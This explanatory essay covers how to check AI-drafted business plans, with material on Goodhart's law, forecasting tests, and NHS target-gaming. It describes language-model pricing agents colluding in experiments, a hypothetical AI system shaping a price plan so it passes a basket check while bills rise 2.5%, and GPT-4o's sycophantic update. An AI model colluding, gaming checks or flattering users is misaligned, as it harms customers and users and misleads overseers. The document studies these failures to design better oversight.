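Clark and Ershov also suggest that regulators could test pricing algorithms against simulated rivals before companies use them. Researchers now run such tests with language models. In a typical experiment, each model sets a price for its own firm each round, after seeing the sales and profit from any earlier rounds. Researchers instruct the models to maximize long-run profit and don't let them send each other messages. They then compare the models' prices with the *competitive price*, at which no seller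 gains by changing its own price alone, and the *monopoly price*, which maximizes the sellers' combined profit.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used markets with four sellers, each with a cost of 1.00 per unit. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. If all four charge 2.05, one seller can raise its profit by about 70% for one round by cutting its price to 1.50, while each rival loses more than half of its profit. The cut would look very successful in a one-round trial, because the trial would end before the rivals responded.

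Despite this temptation, four copies of a small Claude model captured 79% of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly. Four copies of a Gemini model captured 72%, and four copies of a DeepSeek model captured 24%. Four copies of a GPT model captured none, but customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models from different companies didn't by itself reduce collusion. In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price, while Claude and DeepSeek priced slightly below it and earned more. So a firm's profit is a poor guide to whether its own model is pushing prices up.

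Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, are more optimistic about variety. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied one feature of the market at a time. A "patient" seller is one instructed to consider long-term profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
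| Two models, one with less data about its rival | 7% |
| One patient model and one older type of learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A large and a small model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Four sellers barely colluded in this experiment, whereas in Lee's, four Claude sellers came close to monopoly profits. The two studies used different models, prompts and demand formulas, and one reports prices and the other profits, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But a retailer can't draw a general rule from them about how many competitors are enough to prevent collusion.

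The way a company connects a model to its market can also affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested sellers of identical goods, where competition should push prices down almost to cost. Prices stayed high when models chose a price every round from the full history, including rivals' prices. When models worked from summaries and only occasionally updated a range of prices and their probabilities, their prices moved toward the competitive level if they faced copies of themselves. Testing only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

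### How far the laboratory predicts real markets

Economists disagree about how far the results of these experiments apply to actual prices. Skeptics point out that the simulated markets are small and simple, and that even slight differences between sellers can break up collusion. Some argue that the earlier results with learning programs weren't collusion. As Lee summarizes this objection, a program that tries too few prices can get stuck at a high one without having any strategy to keep prices high. Others reply that the programs in some of those experiments punished a rival's price cut and then returned to the high price, as human colluders do. The German stations matched price cuts instantly, which fits this second view, although nobody outside the software companies knows how those programs work.

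There is little real-world data against which to check laboratory results on language models. Keppo and colleagues write that companies have used these models for pricing too recently to produce large-scale public data. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK competition authority, lists only a few real-world studies of pricing algorithms of any kind and finds "no overall consensus". The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) reports few enforcement cases, most of them about familiar offenses such as price-fixing. The shortage of cases is weak evidence that tacit collusion is rare, because in most countries companies can legally adopt pricing software independently, even if prices then rise.

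Researchers also disagree about the simplest remedy, which is to tell the model not to collude. The CMA suggests that companies consider doing this, and Keppo and colleagues found that a GPT model responded to such an instruction. But Lee describes another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt didn't.

The retail chain could still use a simulation to look for obvious trouble, such as a pricing agent that instantly matches every cut. If the agent behaves well, the result holds only for the rivals, prompt and data in the simulation. Once the plan is running, the chain should also record the cost of a standard basket of groceries at its competitors, and compare towns on the plan with towns still waiting for it. It should expect to do this for a long time. Lee notes that language models in earlier experiments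 reached high prices within a few dozen rounds, but a few dozen rounds is most of a year for a grocer that changes prices weekly.

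## Measures that improve while the harm grows

Suppose the retail chain also prices a standard basket of 50 products in its own stores, and the gate lets a plan continue only if the basket doesn't get more expensive. Those products account for 10% of what customers spend. An AI system that knows the list can propose cutting their prices by 2% and raising all the others by 3%. The basket gets cheaper, while the average bill changes by

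$$0.10 \times (-2\%) + 0.90 \times 3\% = +2.5\%.$$

The measure is quick and precise, and it fails only because the system designed the plan to pass it. The chain could expose the trick by repricing customers' past purchases, but to detect exhausted employees it relies on measures that a plan or a store manager can improve without helping anyone.

This problem is usually called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy, that statistical relationships tend to break down once somebody uses them for control.

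### Four ways a proxy fails under pressure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. One, the *regressional* effect, arises because selecting for a high proxy also selects for errors in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests.

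The *extremal* effect occurs when pursuing a high score leads to conditions where nobody has observed how the proxy relates to the goal. Among a chain's stores that spend between 9% and 12% of sales on wages, those that spend less may be better run. But a plan that cuts wages to 5% of sales might leave one person alone in the shop at night, and the chain has no records of a store like that.

A *causal* effect occurs when somebody raises the proxy by a route that doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained to score well with an automated judge, uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. (Customer visits misled the chain's retention forecast in much the same way, without anybody trying to game them.)

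The *adversarial* effect requires another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, possibly a legend, in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws* describes the models of 2022 as unlikely to be able to manipulate a score on purpose, but warns that later ones might be.

### How much of a measured gain is real

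A simple model gives the size of the regressional effect. Let $v$ be a plan's true value and $e$ the error in the measure, so that the measured gain is $m = v + e$. Both vary from plan to plan around an average of zero, with variances $V$ and $E$. If they are independent and normally distributed, then

$$\text{expected } v = m \times \frac{V}{V+E}.$$

The fraction is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between plans. With $V = 1$ and $E = 1$, half of a measured gain is real on average. If $E$ rises to 9, only a tenth is real.

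The next table shows what happens when an AI system drafts many plans and submits the one with the highest score.

| Error variance | Plans compared | Average winning score | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 plans, the winner under the poorer measure scores more than twice as high as the winner under the better measure, but has less than half the value. A manager who saw only the scores would prefer the poorer measure.

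Even so, more searching always helps a little in this model, because the winner's true value keeps rising. For the harm to grow as the score improves, one of the assumptions has to fail. The most fragile is probably independence. Unpaid overtime, for example, raises recorded productivity and exhausts employees, so the error goes up as the true value goes down. If $C$ is the covariance between value and error, the share becomes

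$$\frac{V+C}{V+E+2C}.$$

With $V = 1$, $E = 9$ and $C = -2$, this is $-1/6$, so a plan that scores six points higher is on average one point worse.

The distribution of the errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a normal distribution. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme differences in true value, a higher score can go with a lower true value among the top-scoring options. A rota simulator with a rare bug that reports enormous savings would behave like this, because the top-ranked rotas would be the ones that triggered the bug.

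The model also assumes that the measure stays the same, but a ratio can change its meaning when its denominator grows. In *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, Alenezi (2026) warns that this can happen with the standard measures of software delivery. If a team goes from 100 releases with 10 failures to 200 releases with 15, its failure rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, but its users experience 50% more failures. Alenezi also simulated teams in which AI agents repaired failing tests and handled incidents. Releases became 31% to 34% more frequent and recovery became faster, but more defects reached users in the team with the stronger engineering practices. The effect depended on how often an automatic repair hid a defect instead of fixing it. The simulation shows what could happen, but not how often it does.

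### GPT-4o: a staged rollout that passed

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users. They liked it, so the company released it to everyone, then withdrew it a few days later. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it favored answers that please people over honest or sensible ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

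OpenAI had put the update through several checks. Offline tests covered math, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which some users received the new model while others kept the old one. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

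The offline and A/B test results were generally good. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprinted New York Times report, adds that several candidate versions reached A/B testing. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

Accounts of the warning differ. OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", and that some worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which wasn't an explicit part of their testing. According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behavior discouraged it and staff had been discussing the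 risk for some time. Management chose to release the model based on its good numbers, despite the testers' unease.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use over the next two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, engineers quickly reduced it by changing the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling the model "too sycophantic and annoying".

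Within three days, public use exposed a fault that had appeared as an improvement in the A/B test. A larger A/B test with the same measures would only have confirmed more precisely that users liked the model. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so the same kind of rating helped both to train the model and to judge it. OpenAI believes adding the ratings helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

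Outsiders could probably see the problem because they read conversations in which the model was flattering someone else. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes a related suggestion by the AI researcher John Schulman that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

Public use exposed the obvious part of the fault, but perhaps not all of it. The New York Times report (2025), republished in The Star, dates one of the first signs to March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails came before this update, so restoring the previous version wouldn't have helped the people who wrote them.

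Sources also disagree about the company's motives. The Decoder relays a report that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success at ChatGPT. Lambert thinks the release was an error in training and evaluation, and that the people who shape models' behavior aren't trying to raise retention. The motive hardly matters for the design of a gate, since a flattering model passes a test of return visits whether or not anyone wanted it to flatter.

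OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and try an early testing phase with volunteers. It said that behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### Harmful conversations that users rate highly

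Ratings can mislead on other chatbots as well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first filtered out conversations where disempowerment was unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments with the AI's, or hand over personal decisions and messages to the AI. The study measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

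Severe cases were rare, at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those on software development. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe distortions of belief alone in that time.

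The team applied the same ratings to over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of harm. When the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened, the share fell well below average for actions and moral judgments. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it ("it wasn't me"). But the share remained above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief.

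This last group is a problem for any gate that relies on user satisfaction, even satisfaction measured later. OpenAI said in its first statement on GPT-4o, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with messages that people regret, but it may do little for people who remain convinced that conspirators are following them and are grateful to the chatbot for confirming it.

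The ratings don't prove that people like these conversations *because* they are disempowering. Users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier is also rough. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the errors could still be substantial, especially in rates as low as 1 in 1,300.

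One experiment also found less damage than the ratings might suggest. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the best with a *preference model*, a program of the kind used to score answers during training. Selecting more strongly for a high score barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the score didn't add much harm, but it didn't protect people from it either. This preference model was trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did better than raw approval.

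### England's eight-minute ambulances

Public services have decades of experience with measures that people are under pressure to improve. From 2001, England's health department published a star rating for each public health care organization, based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers with poor figures risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examines what followed.

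Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. This looked like a good measure of what matters, and *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* quotes an official estimate that meeting the target could save up to 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 with heart attacks. The target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services reached only 40% of these calls in time. After the target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

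Inspectors then found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Their records showed a jump in responses at eight minutes and a drop just after, whereas in accurate records the number falls gradually after the most common times. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, with some putting under 10% of emergency calls in that category and others over 50%. Some allegedly moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns, which would have improved the overall figure while rural patients waited longer.

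Hospitals had to treat, admit or discharge emergency patients within four hours. The official share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring. Others left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls.

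The official figure for patients seen within four hours was 96% in 2004/05. In patient surveys, which the hospitals didn't control, only 77% said they were seen that quickly, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but the increase suggests a real improvement, though care was much slower than the official figure implied.

The worst documented harm occurred when one hospital met its target for new eye appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that is probably an underestimate.

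Bevan himself later defended the targets, arguing in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009) that they had brought real improvements in care. The best evidence is a comparison with the rest of the UK, which had no star ratings. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Auditors found improper changes to nearly 6,000 English waiting-list records, but false records probably explain only part of such a large gap. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody audited the figures systematically.

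Ambulance officials later changed both the target time and what counted as meeting it. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports a new target of seven minutes, based on when the *right* vehicle arrives. This closes one loophole that people had already used.

### Protecting the measures

The patient survey was a useful check because the hospitals neither chose nor recorded the answers. The retail chain could have an outside firm survey its employees and keep the results out of the AI system's data. In the value-and-error model, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans scores 10.3 on a poor measure, but a separate measure with independent errors would give the same plan only 1.0 on average, because the search did not select for that measure's errors. By comparing the two scores, management could see that most of the gain was illusory.

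The chain would have to pay for the survey and wait for its results. It would also be judging managers by a standard they can't see, which they may reasonably resent. The hidden measure would become less secret over time, because each plan it stops reveals something about it, and a system that submits enough plans can work out the rest.

Rotation makes that harder. Rotating the grocery basket is easy, because the chain can draw 50 new products at random after the new prices are fixed. Bevan and Hood recommend this kind of uncertainty, where the procedure is public in advance but the details are disclosed only afterward. They compare it to speed cameras, since drivers may know where a camera is but not whether it is on. Their argument is sensible, but they report no trial of it.

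Rotating which harms are checked has more drawbacks than rotating which products are checked. If the chain checks 3 of 12 possible harms at random in each stage, it has a 75% chance of not checking a particular harm in the first stage, and a 32% chance of not checking it in any of the first four. It also needs a baseline for every measure in the rotation. The chain should keep checking for the most serious harms throughout, and vary only the questions or the timing.

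Using several measures at once avoids those gaps if the measures have different weaknesses. Averaging nine measures, each with an independent error variance of 9, reduces the error variance to 1 and raises the share of a measured gain that is real from a tenth to a half. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the error variance falls only to 5, and the real share rises only to a sixth.

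GPT-4o is an example of correlated errors. Lambert estimates that a release like this involves checking roughly hundreds of signals. But ratings, preferences and return visits all depend on whether users enjoyed the conversation, so they could all be wrong together. For work schedules, the chain might combine an anonymous survey with sick leave and the times when employees clock in and out. A manager who persuades people to postpone their resignations can't easily alter all of these. The main drawback, apart from having to collect the data, is that more checks produce more false alarms. With nine independent checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%.

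Measures that the planner or a manager records also need random audits. In 2002, spot checks of waiting-list data at 41 hospital organizations in England found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. This is direct evidence that audits uncover false figures, but it doesn't show that they deter misreporting, since there was no comparison with organizations that expected no audit.

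Auditors cost money and interrupt work, and the number of visits needed depends on how often one visit finds a problem. Auditors also need to have no stake in the result. Bevan and Hood point out that Soviet officials who supervised factories were judged by the same output figures as the factories, so they tolerated or even encouraged gaming. The chain's auditors shouldn't report to the executive who sponsored the plan.

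Finally, people can notice a problem before anyone has measured it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, commented in 2025 that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI has promised to let such warnings block a launch, but the promise responds to a single case that looks clearer in hindsight. Outsiders don't know how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Lambert notes that models with odd behavior are common and that it can be very hard to say what is off about them.

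Suppose 5% of releases are harmful, and testers object to half of the harmful ones and a tenth of the others. Out of 1,000 releases, they would object to 25 harmful and 95 harmless ones, so about four warnings in five would be false. Permanently blocking all 120 would be very disruptive, but holding each for a week while somebody builds a test for the specific worry would be much less so. For GPT-4o, that would have been a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI added only after the rollback. In the retail chain, an employee representative who says the new rota looks brutal shouldn't have to produce statistics. In response, the chain could keep the plan at 10 stores until an outsider has interviewed the people working the rota.

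## Checking a plan against its own predictions

An employee representative can say that a rota looks brutal without knowing exactly what harm it will do, but whoever proposes the rota should know what it is meant to achieve and by when. A plan depends on an explanation of why it will work, and management can test that explanation within weeks, even when the harm would take years to measure.

Before anyone carries out the plan, its author writes down the causal chain, the steps by which the actions should produce the benefit. Each step gets a measurable prediction with a date and a probability or range. At each checkpoint, someone compares the prediction with the result. If the mismatch is too great, the plan stops, even if nobody has seen any harm, because a plan that isn't working as its author expected may also be having effects that nobody is measuring.

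### Five predictions for the new rotas

Suppose the AI system's argument is that its rotas will put more employees on the shop floor at busy times, which will shorten queues, reduce overtime and raise sales per paid hour. A forecaster turns this argument into five predictions, each with a 90% range, which should contain the result nine times out of ten. After each checkpoint, the forecaster may revise the ranges for later checkpoints, but the original ranges stay on file. The figures are invented.

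| Checkpoint | Step in the plan | 90% range | Result | Evidence against the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | Managers use the rotas as written | 80–95% of shifts unchanged | 88% | 0.56 |
| Week 4 | More staff at busy times shorten queues | 3–4 minutes' wait, down from 5 | 4.6 minutes | 2.8 |
| Week 6 | Better-matched hours reduce overtime | 2–3 hours a month each, down from 4 | 1 hour | 13.9 |
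| Week 8 | Employees can work the new hours | 0.4–0.7 missed shifts a month each | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| Week 12 | Less idle time raises sales per paid hour | Up 1–4% | Up 7% | 38.6 |

By week 12 nobody has complained, and two of the three missed predictions look like good news. If the gate checked only for harm, the plan would go to more stores. But the queues hardly got shorter, so the extra sales per paid hour probably didn't come from having more staff at busy times. One explanation is that employees are finishing their work after they clock out, which would lower both the recorded overtime and the paid hours. We can't tell from these figures whether this is happening, which is a good reason to investigate before expanding the plan.

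### How many misses are too many

If the ranges are accurate, each has a 10% chance of missing. If the misses are also independent, the chance of at least three in five is

$$10\,(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5\,(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.009,$$

or about 0.9%. This calculation is fine for a single look after all five results. Management wants to be able to stop earlier, though, and misses in the same ten stores are unlikely to be independent.

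Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe a kind of test that handles both problems. Imagine a skeptic who starts with $1 and bets against the forecaster, at the forecaster's own odds, putting all the money on each new bet. The more money the skeptic makes, the stronger the evidence that the odds are wrong. If the skeptic believes that the ranges miss half the time, the best strategy multiplies the money by

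$$\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 5 \ \text{ after a miss, and by } \ \frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.56 \ \text{ after a hit.}$$

Three misses and two hits turn the $1 into $5^3 \times (5/9)^2 \approx 38.6$ dollars, the last figure in the table.

Management could stop the plan once the skeptic has $20. To see why this keeps false alarms below 5%, suppose the ranges are accurate. A bet then returns on average

$$0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times \frac{5}{9} = 1,$$

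so the skeptic can't expect to make a profit. Now let the skeptic quit on reaching $20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the average final sum would be more than $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ dollar, which is impossible in a game with no expected profit. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* calls the general result Ville's inequality. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states that evidence of this kind has at most a probability $\alpha$ of *ever* reaching $1/\alpha$, so management can look after every result and stop whenever it likes.

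The argument requires only that each range has at least a 90% chance of containing its result, *given all the results so far*. The results don't have to be independent, and the forecaster may revise later ranges as earlier results come in. For example, if a bus strike lengthens queues in week 4 and will also affect missed shifts in week 8, the forecaster can adjust the week 8 range.

If the forecaster fixes all five ranges at the start, this protection disappears, because one misjudgment can spoil several predictions. Accurate ranges still produce an average of half a miss per five predictions, but the misses could all come together. The chance of three or more could then be as high as one in six. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, show that analysts can't simply multiply the evidence from forecasts made several steps ahead. They multiply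 results that are far enough apart and average the rest. For five predictions that all date from before the launch, that leaves a plain average,

$$\frac{5+5+5+0.56+0.56}{5} \approx 3.2,$$

which is nowhere near 20. The same three misses are strong evidence against a forecaster who had the chance to revise and weak evidence against one who didn't.

The test is likely to catch a plan that its author has misunderstood only if the plan's predictions fail often. If the ranges miss half the time, and independently, the skeptic has a 53% chance of reaching $20 within five predictions and a 79% chance within ten. With accurate ranges, the chance within five predictions is 1.6%. If half of every harmful plan's predictions failed, passing five checkpoints would lower a 20% chance of harm to about 11%, compared with 17% for the surrogate index in the earlier example. But many harmful plans would have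 fewer failed predictions. When the ranges miss less than about 27% of the time, the skeptic tends to lose money, and the test may never raise an alarm.

### Trigger points for ducks and groundwater

Environmental agencies have done something similar for decades, under the name *adaptive management*. They treat a policy as an experiment, monitor the results and revise the policy. Some set *trigger points*, values that lead to a particular action. For instance, a permit to pump groundwater may require the operator to pump less if the water table falls below a certain level. Agreeing on the action in advance matters as much as agreeing on the level, because otherwise the water will already be low when people start to argue about what to do.

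The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used predictions to set hunting rules for mallards since 1995. It keeps several competing models of the population, and each predicts the next spring's count. After the count, the agency gives more weight in its next decision to the models that came closer.

The retailer could borrow this idea by registering a rival explanation along with the plan's own. The gap between the last clock-out and when someone sets the burglar alarm should grow if employees are working unpaid after closing time, but not if the rotas really save time. One prediction on which the two explanations disagree can be more useful than several on which they agree.

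### Who should make the forecasts

The AI system that wrote the plan is a poor choice of forecaster, since wide ranges would protect its plan from the test. A separate forecaster needs a reason to be accurate, which is the purpose of a *proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is the usual example. If $f$ is the forecast probability, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is

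$$(f-y)^2.$$

A forecaster who believes overtime has a 30% chance of rising, and says so, has an expected Brier penalty of $0.3 \times 0.49 + 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.21$. Saying 10% to please management raises it to 0.25. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If overtime rises, a forecast of 1% receives twice the logarithmic penalty of a forecast of 10%, whereas the Brier penalties are 0.98 and 0.81.

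A standard penalty for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. The forecast of a 3-to-4-minute wait gets a penalty of $1 + 20 \times 0.6 = 13$ when the result is 4.6 minutes. A range of 1 to 9 minutes would have had a lower penalty, 8. But if the wait were 3.5 minutes, the wide range would still get 8, while the narrow range would get 1. The betting test doesn't account for width, so management needs this score as well.

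Both kinds of score assume that the forecast doesn't change the result. Suppose the forecaster warns that 60 of the 400 employees will resign, management responds by raising pay, and only 35 resign. The warning scores badly even though it was useful. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a prediction can influence its own outcome, forecasters generally don't get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

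Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing, which prevents those cases. They propose forecasting the outcome separately for each response. The retailer's forecaster would give one figure for resignations if pay stays the same and another if it rises. Either figure can be correct if the forecast affects resignations only through the decision about pay. But Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules can still reward wrong forecasts, because the forecaster has some influence over which figure can be checked.

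### Comparing plans that nobody will carry out

That weakness becomes serious when management uses forecasts to choose between plans. Suppose a forecaster believes plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 5% chance. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, management picks A, and the expected Brier penalty is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. If the forecaster instead claims that A has a 1% chance, management picks B, and the expected penalty is $0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$. Nobody discovers the lie about A because A is never carried out. An accurate forecaster who cares only about the score will therefore prefer a plan that is sure to fail.

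A *decision market* gathers forecasts of this kind from many traders, who bet on what will happen under each option. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that no scoring rule reliably rewards truthful forecasts if the option with the best forecast is always chosen. The known solution is to choose partly at random. Management might follow the forecasts 95% of the time, pick the other plan 5% of the time, and count the scores from those rare choices 20 times as heavily. Wang and Pfeiffer's *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that an organization must then sometimes carry out a plan it expects to be worse, and that the payments to forecasters become large and erratic.

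Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasters on something that management can observe whichever plan it chooses. For example, management could have a consultant privately assess one of the plans and score the forecasters on how well they predict that assessment. Management is then free to pick the plan that looks best. The method worked well in a simulation with two options, where each private signal was right two-thirds of the time. I worry that forecasters in a real company would also learn to predict the consultant's blind spots.

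The retailer can avoid this problem more easily because it has 200 stores. It can run plan A in five randomly chosen stores and plan B in five others, then score the forecasts for both. This trial can detect only harm that shows up in a handful of stores, and some people have to live with the worse plan while it runs.

Random choice also solves a second problem. Bettors forecast what will happen *if* management adopts a plan, which can differ from what the plan will *cause*. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* raises this objection to futarchy, a proposal to let such markets decide policy, and illustrates it with the evidence on vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin live longer, but they are also thinner and richer.

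A small trial on Manifold, a betting site, tested this objection. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B always lands the same way, but traders don't know which way. The market's prices determine which coin somebody flips. If traders expect to learn about coin B before the decision, a bet on it will count mainly if B always lands heads, so the bet is worth more than B's real chance of landing heads. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly pushed coin B's price up to 90%. The economist Robin Hanson, who invented futarchy, calls the flaw minor in the title of his reply, Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*.

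The retailer's managers would have the same problem if they asked how many employees will resign "if we adopt the plan in all 200 stores". They will adopt it only if the pilot goes well, so a low forecast would partly reflect the assumption of a successful pilot. Using a coin toss to decide which stores get the plan removes that distortion.

### How well AI systems forecast

AI systems can now cheaply make dozens of predictions per plan, which would be expensive to get from people. On ordinary questions about world events, the best systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from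 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation.

Part of that success may come from copying prediction markets, since the systems are given the current market price on the benchmark's market questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions scored worse than the price itself, and that none clearly beat it. A system predicting missed shifts in ten grocery stores would have no market price to copy.

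Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus are a cleaner comparison, because the organizers hide the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best systems trailed ten professionals by 20 points per question. Metaculus reports that the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points in spring 2026, over 99 questions. The systems were ahead on the 21 numeric questions, but that is too small a sample to draw much from. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant.

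These averages hide some bad forecasts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents built on eight frontier models on 287 questions. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than someone who always answered 50%.

Checkpoints also need conditional forecasts, a less common kind that predicts what will happen if somebody intervenes. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones about a year before he was writing. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

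In simulated worlds, researchers can test forecasts directly by replaying the same moment a thousand times, with or without a change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models written reports on two strategy games and an epidemic simulation. In the epidemic, the researchers announced a vaccination campaign, and every model they scored forecast infections better than a reference that ignored the vaccine. In one of the games, they revealed a fact about the future and asked the models to update their forecasts. The models usually adjusted them in the right direction but by the wrong amount, so the average forecast didn't improve. An earlier pilot, also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), found that describing a change of government to Opus 4.5 made its forecasts much worse, while an empty "if" clause made no difference.

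The ranges were the weakest part of the models' forecasts. In the game Freeciv, their 90% ranges contained only 22% to 77% of outcomes, depending on the model. Adding the average change seen in other games to the current value gave far better forecasts than any model. Lee and colleagues found a related error in historical US measles data. Outcomes should exceed a forecast's 75th percentile a quarter of the time, but at 20 weeks they exceeded it 82% of the time. The models also overestimated the probability of rare events in the city-building game, at 5% to 30% on average when the true average was 1.5%. All of them ran at the lowest reasoning setting available and saw less of each world than the simulator did, so a current system that reasons at length would probably do better, though nobody has yet shown by how much.

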